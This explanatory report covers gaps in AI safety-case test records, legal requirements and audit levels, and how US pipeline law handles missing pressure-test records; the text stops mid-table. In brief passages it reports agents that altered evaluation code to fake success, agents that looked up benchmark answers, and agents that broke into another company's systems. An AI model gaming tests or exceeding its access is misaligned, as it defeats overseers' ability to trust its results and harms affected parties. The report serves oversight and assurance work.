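# Missing and Unverifiable Test Records in AI Safety Cases

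## What a safety case is and how its test records come to have gaps

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants, railways and military equipment, and since about 2024 AI developers and governments have taken up the idea for the most capable AI models. Much of the evidence in an AI safety case comes from tests in which someone gives the model a task and counts how often it does something it should not. The system's testing history is the full set of such tests before a decision, with their versions, settings, results and failures. A record gap is any part of that history that is missing, incomplete or impossible to check. Assessors, meaning anyone who judges a safety case without having written it, have to decide how a gap affects the argument.

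*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces the practice to the British nuclear industry, which adopted it in 1965 after the Windscale fire of 1957. The regulator sets a goal, and the operator has to show that it has met the goal, using whatever means suit its plant. Other industries adopted the method after later disasters, including the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform. The method also has critics. The review that followed the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006 warned that safety cases could decay into paperwork. Habli and colleagues, who favour the method, admit that industries adopt it because it appears sound rather than because there is conclusive evidence that it works.

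### Claim, argument and evidence

Suppose a retailer wants an AI agent (a system that can use tools as well as answer questions) to handle refunds. The claim is that the agent will not pay out more than £100 without a person's approval. The evidence is 300 test conversations in which it never did. The argument connects the evidence to the claim on the grounds that the test customers pushed as hard as real customers will, the agent tested is the one going live, and the scoring would have caught an oversized refund. If the scoring checked only whether the customer went away satisfied, the test results would not show whether the agent kept to the limit.

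*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticizes one published AI example for placing evidence directly under the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, with no argument connecting the two. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) adds two more components, the objectives that define "safe enough" and the scope within which the case holds. It also treats a system as unsafe by default until the developer argues convincingly otherwise. That default doesn't settle how much a developer can still prove with a damaged record.

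In Buhl and colleagues' process, the developer writes the case before a major decision, an independent party such as an auditor reviews it, and a board or a regulator decides. Sometimes a regulator both reviews the case and makes the decision. Under the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), which is guidance for military projects, a contractor often writes the case, but one person in the project owns it and accepts the risk by authorising it. The owner keeps that responsibility even when following advice from an adviser or a regulator. The owner signs a report that summarises the case. Under the guidance, nobody approves the underlying body of evidence itself, so a report can have a valid signature even though its supporting records have deteriorated since it was signed.

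The decision is often, but not always, about release. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) works through a case for a coding agent at a company called RobotCorp, where the decision is whether to fund more work. The argument is only that RobotCorp could make a full safety case once the controls exist and the tests have met their objectives. A missing test would matter much less in this case than in a case for release.

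Outsiders cannot always tell which kind of safety case they are reading. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) spent about four person-months reviewing Google DeepMind's published argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own aims. They could not establish whether the company had used the argument to decide whether to deploy the model or had written it as research. They also could not tell whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or included its tools, memory and guardrails.

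### What a usable test record contains

A test record is usable when somebody who was not there can work out which system the testers ran, how they ran it and what it did. For an AI system that takes at least the following:

- The checkpoint, which is a saved version of the model at one point in its training, and the safeguards that were active at the time.
- The test harness, meaning the software, tools, prompts and scoring rules through which the testers ran the model, down to the version of the code.
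- The prompts themselves, word for word, including any standing instructions from the model's provider.
- The number of attempts: how many runs, how many tries at each task, and what limits on time or computation.
- The transcripts, which are step-by-step logs of what the model received and what it did in each run.
- The scoring, with the grader's instructions and its decision on every run.
- Exclusions, meaning every run the testers threw out, and why.
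- The date, and the name of a person who answers for the record.

Small differences in these items can change a result substantially. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, includes a made-up model report as a template for developers. In it, the same model scores 47.3% under standard conditions and 63.7% with extra software around it, more computation and the best of five tries. Either figure would mislead without its conditions. Real model reports frequently leave out basic details of method, according to McCaslin and colleagues.

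Transcripts are the bulkiest item on the list and probably the one testers are most tempted to drop. Without them, there may be no record of how an agent passed or failed. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that most agent tests report only pass or fail, so a coding agent that fails on a minor syntax error gets the same mark as one that fails by deleting an entire branch of the code. A pass can be just as uninformative, since some agents have passed by finding the answers online. Transcripts are also hard to rebuild afterwards, because the instructions an agent sees come partly from the benchmark, partly from the software around the model and partly from the provider, and the boundaries between these sources are unclear.

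Software can now write much of the record automatically. Inspect, the testing tool of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), produces a log for every evaluation. According to UK AISI's *Log Files*, the log records the model, the settings, the time of creation, whether the run finished, and the input, output and score of each test item. UK AISI's *Log Viewer*, an older page, also lists the dataset, the scorer and the revision of the code. The log still has gaps by default because, to save storage, Inspect keeps the raw exchange with the model's provider only for the first few calls and for calls that end in an error. Testers can set it to keep the exchange for every call.

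### Seven kinds of gap

Records fall short of that list in seven ways, and they leave an assessor ignorant of different things.

| Gap | Example | What the assessor does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Test never run | The developer meant to test the agent with web access, ran out of time and released it | Whether a test took place, unless the developer admits that it did not; there is no result to find |
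| Run but unrecorded | An engineer tries forty hostile prompts one evening and saves nothing | Whether the test took place, and so its result |
| Record incomplete | A spreadsheet has "pass" beside each run and no transcripts | Whether the stated result is right |
| Record lost | The transcripts disappeared with a closed storage account, and only an index survives | The result; without the index, the test's existence too |
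| Record withheld | The developer keeps back its bioweapons results for security reasons | The result; if the developer keeps quiet about it, the test's existence too |
| Record possibly altered | Eleven scores changed from "fail" to "pass" after the run, with no reason noted | Which version of the result is true |
| Sound record, but of another version or from a faulty test environment | Full transcripts exist, for a checkpoint two months older than the released one | What the released system would have done in a working test |

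When a test certainly took place and only its result is in doubt, the assessor knows how many results are missing. If 200 runs have no transcripts, the assessor can ask how many of them would have to be failures to matter. If the assessor doesn't know that a test took place, it can't be counted this way, and the tests on file become weaker evidence because they may have been selected for their results. If an agent breaks its rules in 2% of runs, and its developer tests in batches of 50 and keeps only the batches without violations, about 36% of batches will be kept by luck. After about 33 batches, the developer will have about 12 clean ones, or 600 runs without a violation, each with a flawless transcript. An assessor who read all 600 transcripts could not tell from them that another 1,050 runs had taken place.

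A plan that the developer registers in advance gives some protection against this. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting AI tests, includes a public commitment, made before the run, to hypotheses, methods, decision rules and allowed deviations. An assessor who has such a plan can see which tests the records should include. Inspect helps in a smaller way. According to UK AISI, it writes a log even when a run crashes or somebody interrupts it, and a retry creates a new file instead of overwriting the old one, although someone can still delete the old file.

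If a developer withholds a test record without saying that it exists, an assessor may not know whether the test was run. Barrett and colleagues wanted to see the hazard and risk analysis behind DeepMind's safety case but could not tell whether it existed, only that DeepMind had not published it with its paper. They recommend that developers say when further evidence exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, show it to trusted reviewers under controlled access. Even if a developer says only that the evidence exists, the assessor knows what to ask for.

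It is hard to rule out that a test record has been altered. Inspect has a function for correcting scores, which keeps the original value, the editor's name and the reason for the change. But a log is only a file, and Inspect will also save a version that someone has changed without using this function. An empty edit history is therefore weak evidence that nobody changed the scores. AI agents can also tamper with results. Kirgis and colleagues cite some that modified the evaluation code so that it reported success whatever they had done.

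The gap in the last row of the table is easy to miss because the record itself has nothing wrong with it. The UK Ministry of Defence expects a contractor who relies on data from earlier use to show that the data apply to the updated system. Similarly, when a developer tested only earlier or alternative versions of a model, McCaslin and colleagues ask for an estimate of how far the capabilities of those versions differ from those of the released model. They warn that earlier snapshots are often less capable.

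There are documented cases of faulty test environments. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports that an agent in the official code of TAU-bench, an agent benchmark, came with examples taken from the benchmark itself. The team found the leak by reading logs and dropped that agent from its analysis. Kirgis and colleagues also list a scoring bug in HCAST, another set of agent tasks, that led to a 16% underestimate for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a safety test, such faults can make a system look safer than it is. If the delete command does not work in the test environment, for example, an agent that tries to delete something it shouldn't may still pass.

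### Six hundred runs and no violation

The following invented test record has several of these gaps, and this report uses it later to compare ways of treating them. A developer has built an agent that works inside a company's computer systems with set permissions, such as permission to read some files and change others. The developer claims in the safety case that the agent exceeds its permissions in at most 1% of runs, at 95% one-sided confidence. As evidence, the developer reports 600 test runs with no violation.

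An assessor asks for the test records. Transcripts survive for 240 runs. Another 200 appear only in a summary table for the released model, where someone entered a zero, and the assessor can't check what the agent did. The developer ran a further 100 on an earlier checkpoint. The last 60 are mentioned only in a staff member's message, so the assessor may reasonably wonder whether they happened.

Taken at face value, the 600 runs more than support the claim. Let p be the chance of a violation in any one run. The chance of n runs in a row without a violation is then (1 − p)^n, which shrinks as p grows. The upper bound is the value of p at which that chance has shrunk to 5%:

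(1 − p)^n = 0.05, and therefore p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 600 this gives 1 − 0.05^(1/600), or about 0.50%. If the true rate were any higher, the chance of seeing no failures in 600 tests would be below 5%. At a true rate of 1%, the most that the claim allows, that chance would be about 0.24%. "One-sided" means that the bound limits the rate only from above, which is the direction that matters for a safety claim. The result does not mean that there is a 95% probability of the rate being under 0.50%. That conclusion would also require an estimate, made before the tests, of how likely the various rates were.

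Setting p = 1% in the same equation and solving for n gives 299 clean runs, rounded up. If every run counts, the developer has about twice as many as the claim needs.

The formula assumes that the runs are independent and representative. Runs are not independent if their outcomes are correlated. Suppose the 600 runs were 40 tasks with 15 attempts at each, and the agent did the same thing on all 15 attempts at a task. Then there are only 40 separate results, and with n = 40 the bound rises to 7.2%. Most real agents would fall between this case and full independence. Representative runs resemble the situations the agent will meet in use, in roughly the same proportions, including any in which users try to push it past its limits.

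The calculation also assumes that the 600 runs are the only ones conducted and that the scoring would have caught every violation. The assessor can check the scoring against the 240 surviving transcripts, but not for the 200 runs in the summary table, for which the only record is a count of zero violations.

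## What current rules and standards require of AI test records

The developer with 600 reported runs may not have broken any law by losing transcripts, depending on where it sells the agent, what customers use the agent for and whether it trained a very large model itself. As of late 2026, the clearest legal duty to keep test logs is in the European Union's AI Act, but that part of the Act doesn't apply yet. The American state laws mostly require developers to publish a summary of their tests and let them decide which supporting records to keep.

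### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its most detailed record-keeping duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI that screens job applicants or scores people's credit, and AI components that keep regulated products safe. An agent would be high-risk if a company used it to sort job applications, but not merely because it had permission to read and change the company's files.

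The EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system (whoever develops it and sells it under their own name) to draw up technical documentation before putting the system on the market. Under Annex IV, this documentation must include the software versions, the testing procedures, the main characteristics of the test data, the metrics, and "test logs and all test reports dated and signed by the responsible persons". These requirements cover much of what makes a test record usable, including the name of someone who answers for it. But the Act doesn't define a test log. A provider could argue that a signed spreadsheet with "pass" beside each of 200 runs is one, even though an assessor couldn't tell from it what the agent did.

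The provider must keep the documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market and show it to national authorities on request. The provider must also keep, for at least six months, the logs that a high-risk system generates automatically in use, but these record the system's operation and not its testing.

If the documentation is missing, the national authority that monitors products on the market must order the provider to correct this by a deadline. If the provider doesn't, the authority restricts or bans the system, or has it withdrawn. Fines can be up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover for breaching a provider's duties, and up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover for giving authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

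Some systems also need approval from a notified body, an outside organisation that a national authority has authorised to check products. *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation* (Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues, 2026) traces the procedure for AI safety components in machinery. Under Annex VII of the Act, the notified body can get access to the datasets, further evidence and, if necessary, the model itself. It may also require the provider to run more tests, and if it isn't satisfied with the provider's testing, it must carry out adequate tests itself, as appropriate. No other rule in these laws deals as plainly with inadequate test evidence. An assessor with these powers wouldn't have to decide how much 200 runs without transcripts are worth, because it could have the agent tested again.

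This rule has limited reach because providers of most systems that are high-risk because of their use, including hiring tools, check their own conformity, and no notified body reads the test logs before the sale. Locherer and colleagues mention a potential shortage of notified bodies and find that concrete, systematic methods those bodies would accept for AI are still lacking. The duties haven't begun. In 2026 the EU postponed them to December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use and to August 2028 for those in regulated products.

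### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

A different part of the Act covers general-purpose models, such as the large language models that agents run on. Since August 2025, their providers have had to keep technical documentation that describes how they tested the model and gives the results. The Act sets further duties for models with "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model that took more than 10^25 computing operations to train. Annex XI requires providers of these models to describe in detail their evaluation strategies, including results, criteria and metrics, and any adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. Unlike Annex IV, it does not require signed logs or any equivalent. A provider must therefore keep more raw test evidence for a tool that ranks job applicants than for a general-purpose model with systemic risk.

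The European Commission, through its AI Office, can demand this documentation and any further information it needs to check compliance. If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate the model, or appoint independent experts to do so, through an API or the source code. It can then require the provider to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, including for sending incomplete information or refusing access. The Commission has had these powers since August 2026 but doesn't have to use them, so a gap in a test record leads to a new test only if the Commission decides to investigate.

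The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, gives providers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter, which covers models with systemic risk, commit to keeping a detailed description of their evaluations, including the results, for at least ten years after a model goes on the market. They also agree to send the AI Office a report on each model, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the office asks.

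Five samples are enough to show a reader what a test looked like, but far too few to check its result. If 1% of the runs in an evaluation contained a violation that the scoring missed, five random samples would include one of those runs about 5% of the time.

The chapter also requires a company to leave a safety margin when it decides whether a risk is acceptable. The margin accounts for weaknesses in the company's own assessment, such as tests that failed to draw out everything the model can do. A company could reasonably treat missing records as another such weakness, although the chapter gives no formula for the size of the margin.

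### California, New York and Illinois

Developers can prepare for the European and American rules together. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, covers both models with systemic risk under the EU Act and "frontier models" as California defines them. The American laws require less to back up such a framework. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are very similar in scope and substance, according to DLA Piper (2026), except that Illinois adds audits. Their main duties apply to large frontier developers, which are companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. These laws would probably not cover the developer of the 600-run agent unless it had trained such a model itself.

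Since 1 January 2026, SB 53 has required large developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments, including the results, when they release a new frontier model. Developers can redact the summary to protect trade secrets or security, but must keep the unredacted information for five years. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The statute contains no general duty to keep test logs or transcripts.

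An early print of the RAISE bill in the New York Senate, S. 6953-A, would have required large developers to record the specific tests and results behind any assessment of a frontier model, in enough detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure. Developers would have had to keep this information for as long as the model was deployed, plus five years. An independent auditor with access to unredacted material could have examined it each year. However, the bill required developers to record the information only "as and when reasonably possible".

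It also wouldn't have guaranteed that transcripts were kept. A third party can repeat a test from the prompts, harness and settings alone, so a developer could probably have complied by keeping those and a list of results while discarding the transcripts. An assessor could then have repeated the 200 runs in the summary table, but could not have checked the original count of zero.

The amended RAISE Act no longer requires test records detailed enough to repeat the tests. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repeals the article that the legislature added in 2025 and replaces it with one that has no such requirement. The amendment also drops the independent audit, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. New York adopted the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible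 AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The replacement text follows California's approach. A large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and state how far outside evaluators were involved. It can do this in a system card, the report that companies usually publish with a new model. The developer must also send a state office summaries of its assessments of risk from internal use, normally every three months. The five-year retention rule covers only what the developer redacted from a published document, so it does not cover a transcript that was never in the document.

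Under the amended Act, a missing test record doesn't bring a penalty by itself. The attorney general can seek penalties when a developer fails to publish a required document, makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, fails to report an incident, or breaks its own safety framework. The maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, down from $10 million and $30 million in S. 6953-A.

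Some of these requirements could apply indirectly to missing or unverifiable records. If a developer promises in its framework to keep every transcript and doesn't, it has violated the framework. If it claims a low catastrophic risk based on 600 clean runs but can verify only 240, the claim might be misleading, although the Act excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The state office can also write rules on further reporting, so it could restore some of the lost detail without a new statute.

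Before Illinois acted, Akerman pointed out that neither California nor New York has a clear way to verify that a developer follows its own framework. Illinois became the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Act also sets requirements for audit access, reporting, retention and publication, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* explains that the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency will enforce the law, and that private individuals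 cannot sue under it.

An Illinois auditor will compare a developer's practices with the commitments in its framework. The auditor has a reason to ask for transcripts if the developer has committed to keeping them, but may find a developer with no transcripts fully compliant if the framework doesn't mention them. If the developer can't produce a record it should have, the auditor seems to have discretion over how to report this, though financial auditors have standard forms of opinion for such a scope limitation.

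California's AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and would give people a way to report auditor misconduct. This would make it easier to find out who had vouched for a test record, but the bill would not require developers to keep such records.

### How much an auditor takes on trust

An audit can mean anything from a few weeks with a model to permanent inspection of the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers which kind of audit they have. The levels have no legal force. At each higher level the auditor sees more and relies less on the company's word.

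| Level and duration | Access | What the auditor takes on trust | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited: weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model through a programming interface, with safety filters on or off; some internal information; written statements by the company | Most of what the company states about itself | The auditor's own tests turned up no glaring problem in this system |
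| AAL-2, moderate: months at least | Samples of training and testing logs; the safety case; partial access to the model's internals; staff interviews | That the sampled areas resemble the rest, and that the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | The company ran its tests as described and followed its release rules for this model |
| AAL-3, high: several years | All models in full; detailed logs of checkable origin; any process or decision; continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works, and that at least one auditor is honest and competent | The company has no undisclosed training run above an agreed size |
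| AAL-4, very high: continuous | Tamper-evident logs across the whole infrastructure; model weights; inspections at short notice | That nobody has a wholly new means of evasion or a way to break well-studied cryptography | The company kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to cheat |

An AAL-1 auditor who read that 600 runs had produced no violations would largely have to accept the claim, and would learn more by running new tests on the agent. An AAL-2 auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests, which can expose selective reporting even after the unfavourable records are gone. If the developer whose agent breaks its rules in 2% of runs kept only the clean batches, an auditor who repeated 150 of those runs would have about a 95% chance of seeing at least one violation.

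Reading a sample of old logs is less powerful. Suppose the scoring missed a violation in five of the 240 surviving transcripts. An auditor who read 20 transcripts at random would miss all five about 64% of the time. The auditor would also learn nothing about the other 360 runs.

Brundage and colleagues expect an AAL-3 audit to uncover most concealment. They expect auditors to detect even relatively small hidden jobs on a company's computers, such as a discarded batch of test runs, only at AAL-4. Ruling out unreported tests, which are the hardest gap to see from the records, may therefore require the most intrusive audit.

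That audit doesn't exist yet. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues described AAL-1 as achievable and AAL-2 as possible by mid-year with some investment. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if significant investment began soon. Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2 and several million a year for the higher levels. They recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. OpenAI has since agreed to give four outside evaluators some of the access that AAL-2 involves, including evaluation data and model checkpoints, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

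Under this scheme, a damaged testing history lowers the level of assurance an auditor can offer. Without detailed logs, an auditor can still do AAL-1 work but has no basis for an AAL-3 conclusion. Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to state the conditions under which they hold and to expire when those conditions change. An auditor who had tested the older checkpoint in the 600-run example would then have to say whether the finding still held after the update.

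### OpenAI's guidelines and tamper-resistant logs

Developers have begun to set documentation rules for themselves and to apply them to decisions made before release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) covers reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the scores it gets. OpenAI holds that a developer should need structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. It calls this an aspiration and acknowledges that matching the rigour of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

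The guidelines followed an incident in July in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators depend on the agents' transcripts after such an incident. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI recommends keeping transcripts in tamper-proof form, such as in write-once storage, so that investigators can rely on them and nobody edits them by accident.

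Write-once storage blocks any change to a stored file, usually until a set date. The tamper-evident logging in AAL-4 is meant to reveal changes after they happen. In a common design, each entry carries a short fingerprint computed from its contents and the previous entry's fingerprint. If someone alters an old entry, its fingerprint no longer matches, and neither do the later ones. Someone who controlled the whole log could recompute every fingerprint, so an outsider needs to hold a copy of a recent one to detect the change.

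Either method would help if eleven scores in a record had changed from "fail" to "pass" with no reason given. Write-once storage would preserve the original scores, and fingerprints would at least let the assessor know that someone had changed them. Neither method shows that the log was accurate when the software wrote it, or that it includes every run. If a tester tries forty hostile prompts on another machine, those runs may never reach the store. To find them, an assessor needs another source, such as a test plan registered in advance or the bills for computing time.

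The guidelines also make particular people responsible for the documentation. *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes a review in which several senior managers can each veto the training run. The managers in charge of the run answer for the safety case, and it counts in their performance reviews. OpenAI also wants training teams to be able to trace every later use of a model that turns out to be misaligned, such as generating data or scoring other models. Assessors would benefit from a similar record of which model graded each test result, because a faulty grader puts every score it gave in doubt.

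These guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model inside or outside the company. By 18 November OpenAI had introduced a safety case process and required a safety review before a model could advance to each new stage, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A reviewer with a veto could stop a run over missing transcripts. But the company set these rules for itself and can change them.

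### Reporting standards and rules for gaps

Readers outside the company usually see only the published report. STREAM, by McCaslin and colleagues, is a voluntary standard for these reports. Reports often leave out details of method, and readers then can't tell whether the developer withheld them or never recorded them. The state laws do little about this because a developer can satisfy them with a summary of an assessment that omits those details.

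STREAM has a rule for one kind of gap, tests run on a different version of the model. In the 600-run example, the developer would have to estimate how much the older checkpoint used in 100 of the runs differs from the released one, and defend that estimate. The EU's rules go further by allowing an outside body to demand more evidence or run new tests. None of these instruments specifies how much weight an assessor should give the 200 runs recorded only as a zero in a table.

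| Instrument | Status in late 2026 | Test record | Rule for a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 | Test logs and signed test reports, for ten years | Yes: a notified body, where the Act requires one, can demand more tests or run its own; authorities can order correction and then withdrawal |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In application; enforcement powers since August 2026 | Description of testing, with results | Yes, at the Commission's discretion: it can evaluate the model itself |
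| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | Voluntary | Detailed description of evaluations, for ten years; at least five random samples from each | Partly: a safety margin for uncertainty in the assessment |
| California SB 53 | In force | Published summary; redacted information for five years | No, record only |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Published summary; redacted information for five years | No, record only |
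| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 | Published summary; yearly independent audit | Apparently a matter for the auditor's judgment |
| California AB 1405 | Bill introduced in 2025 | None; a register of auditors | No |
| AI Assurance Levels | Proposal | Depends on the level, from written statements to tamper-evident logs | Partly: weaker evidence supports only a lower level |
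| OpenAI's training guidelines | The company's own policy | Safety documentation; transcripts in tamper-proof storage | Partly: senior reviewers can veto the run |
| STREAM | Voluntary | Published details of method and results | For tests of another version only: estimate the difference |

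## How United States pipeline law treats missing pressure-test records

United States pipeline law sets out in detail what a company must do when it can't document a safety test, which most of the AI rules do not. The requirements are in section 192.624 of Title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations and apply to onshore steel transmission lines, the large pipelines that carry natural gas at high pressure. Each line has a maximum allowable operating pressure (MAOP), the highest pressure at which it may run. An operator without good records of the test behind that limit may have to establish it again, using one of six methods. The Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), the federal regulator, adopted the section in 2019, nine years after an explosion in California exposed serious errors in a pipeline's records.

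### The San Bruno rupture

On the evening of 9 September 2010, a 30-inch-diameter gas pipeline burst in a residential area of San Bruno, California. The fire killed eight people, destroyed 38 homes and damaged 70 more, according to the *Safety Recommendation* (2011) from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigated the accident. The pipeline's owner, Pacific Gas and Electric Company (PG&E), took 95 minutes to stop the flow of gas.

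PG&E's records listed the pipe as seamless steel of a standard grade, X42. The NTSB (2011) found that it was a series of short pieces with several types of welded seam. Nobody knew the specifications of these pieces, which may have been weaker than the pipe in the records. There were six pieces, each five or six feet long. Some seams had welds only on the outside, a defect that officials thought a visual inspection could easily have found, according to the Los Angeles Times' *San Bruno pipeline explosion*. The NTSB's chair remarked that even a layperson could see the welds, according to the California regulator CPUC's *NTSB Finding of Inaccurate PG&E Recordkeeping*. The entry in the records was also implausible in itself, because no manufacturer made such seamless pipe at the time, according to ISHN's *Pacific Gas & Electric at fault in San Bruno blast*.

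The NTSB traced the rupture to 1956, when PG&E relocated this part of the line and installed the badly welded section. A flaw in one seam grew over the decades until the pipe burst while electrical work at a terminal was causing the pressure to rise. The pressure at a downstream station was 386 pounds per square inch (psi) when it began to fall. The line's limit was 400 psi, so the pipe seems to have failed at a pressure that PG&E could legally use.

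The NTSB thought that a pressure test would probably have exposed the defect. In a hydrostatic test, the operator fills the pipe with water and raises the pressure well above normal operating pressure, for example to 125% of the desired limit, to see whether the pipe holds. But California and the federal government had both exempted existing pipelines from testing, so PG&E did not have to show that this one had been tested. The NTSB counted the exemptions among the factors that contributed to the accident. Officials had added the federal exemption at the last stage of writing the 1970 rules, without seeking public comment. This "grandfather clause" let an operator set a line's pressure limit at the highest pressure it had run at in the five years before the rules.

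In January 2011 the NTSB told PG&E to search for records that would support its pressure limits. According to *Pacific Gas & Electric Pipeline Rupture in San Bruno, CA*, if PG&E couldn't assemble adequate records, it was to run hydrostatic tests and spike tests, which briefly raise the pressure even higher. The NTSB later asked PHMSA to abolish the grandfather clause and have operators test every gas transmission line from before 1970. PHMSA kept the clause but made many of the lines that rely on it subject to the six methods.

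An operator may have tested a pipe in that period even if no test record survives. The Northeast Gas Association's *Leading Practices in MAOP Reconfirmation* (2025) points out that many operators who used the grandfather clause had also tested their pipes. Others set the limit at the lowest of several figures, including the design pressure and the test pressure. If the design pressure was the lowest, even by a few pounds, it became the limit, and some operators kept only the paperwork for that figure.

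### Traceable, verifiable and complete

The NTSB wanted PG&E's records to be "traceable, verifiable, and complete". PHMSA adopted the phrase for the whole industry and explained it in a 2012 Federal Register bulletin.

| Term | Meaning | Acceptable | Not acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traceable | The record links clearly to original information about this pipe | Records from the pipe mill; a purchase requisition; drawings of the line as built, with strength, seam type, wall thickness and diameter | In many cases, a copy of the original data with no supporting document, since the copyist may have made errors |
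| Verifiable | A separate document confirms the information | The contract specification for a pressure test, together with pressure charts or field logs; a purchase order for pipe, together with a laboratory test of a sample cut from it | In general, an affidavit on its own, or one that the witness signed long after the test |
| Complete | A signature, date or other mark shows that someone finalised the record | A test record with the pipe segment, the tester, the duration, the test medium, the temperatures, the pressure readings and, where it matters, the elevation | A record that a test began, failed and restarted, with no clear sign that the pipe passed; a record that nobody can link to a particular segment |

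PHMSA accepts an affidavit only as a supplement to other evidence, and only from someone who had reason to know about the test and signed the affidavit at the time of the test. An engineer who remembers a successful 1962 test can't replace the missing record by swearing to it today.

A 2023 draft guide from the American Gas Association allows a single record to meet the standard. This is hard to reconcile with PHMSA's definition of "verifiable" unless that record includes its own confirmation, such as a pressure chart attached to a signed log.

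Most of the 600 AI test runs would fail this standard. The summary table for 200 runs is a copy with no supporting document. The staff message about 60 runs is like an affidavit, and would be weak evidence if its author wrote it long after the runs. The records of the 100 runs on the older checkpoint are like good records for a different segment of pipe. Even the 240 transcripts would need separate confirmation, perhaps from computing bills.

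An operator can't base a pressure limit on incomplete records. PHMSA advises "a more conservative approach" where the records are unknown or unknowable. The operator may also have to examine the pipe in the ground, measure the strength of its steel or test it again.

### Which pipelines have to comply

Section 192.624 covers two groups of pipelines, according to the August 2026 text of *Maximum allowable operating pressure reconfirmation* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. The first group is lines that lack traceable, verifiable and complete pressure-test records and run through either a "high consequence area", broadly a place where a rupture could harm many people, or a Class 3 or Class 4 location. The Federal Register's *Pipeline Safety* (2026) explains that classes run from 1 to 4 and depend on the number of occupied buildings within 220 yards of the pipe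 along any continuous mile. A line through empty country can therefore lack such records without coming under this part of the rule.

The second group is lines whose limit comes from the grandfather clause, even if their records are perfect. The section covers them if they run through the same kinds of place and the limit stresses the steel to at least 30% of its specified minimum yield strength, the stress at which it begins to deform permanently. It also covers some lines in "moderate consequence areas", if an inspection device can travel through the pipe.

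A letter from PHMSA (2025) describes one grandfathered line in a Class 3 location. At the line's pressure limit of 650 psi, the stress in the steel is about 33% of its yield strength, so the line falls within the second group even though the records supporting that limit meet the standard. In the five years before October 2019, the line's pressure never rose above 300 psi.

Operators had to write their procedures by July 2021. They must finish the work on half of the affected mileage by 3 July 2028 and on all of it by 2 July 2035. If a segment comes under the section later, for instance because a developer builds houses beside it, the operator has until the 2035 deadline or up to four years from that point, whichever is later. PHMSA can extend a deadline by up to a year. The section doesn't require a lower pressure in the meantime, so an operator could run a line with a missing test record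 at its old limit until almost 25 years after San Bruno.

### The six methods

Operators can choose among the six methods, although some are allowed only for certain lines. The last column of the table shows the result for a line whose highest recent pressure was 500 psi.

| Method | What the operator does | New limit |
|---|---|---|
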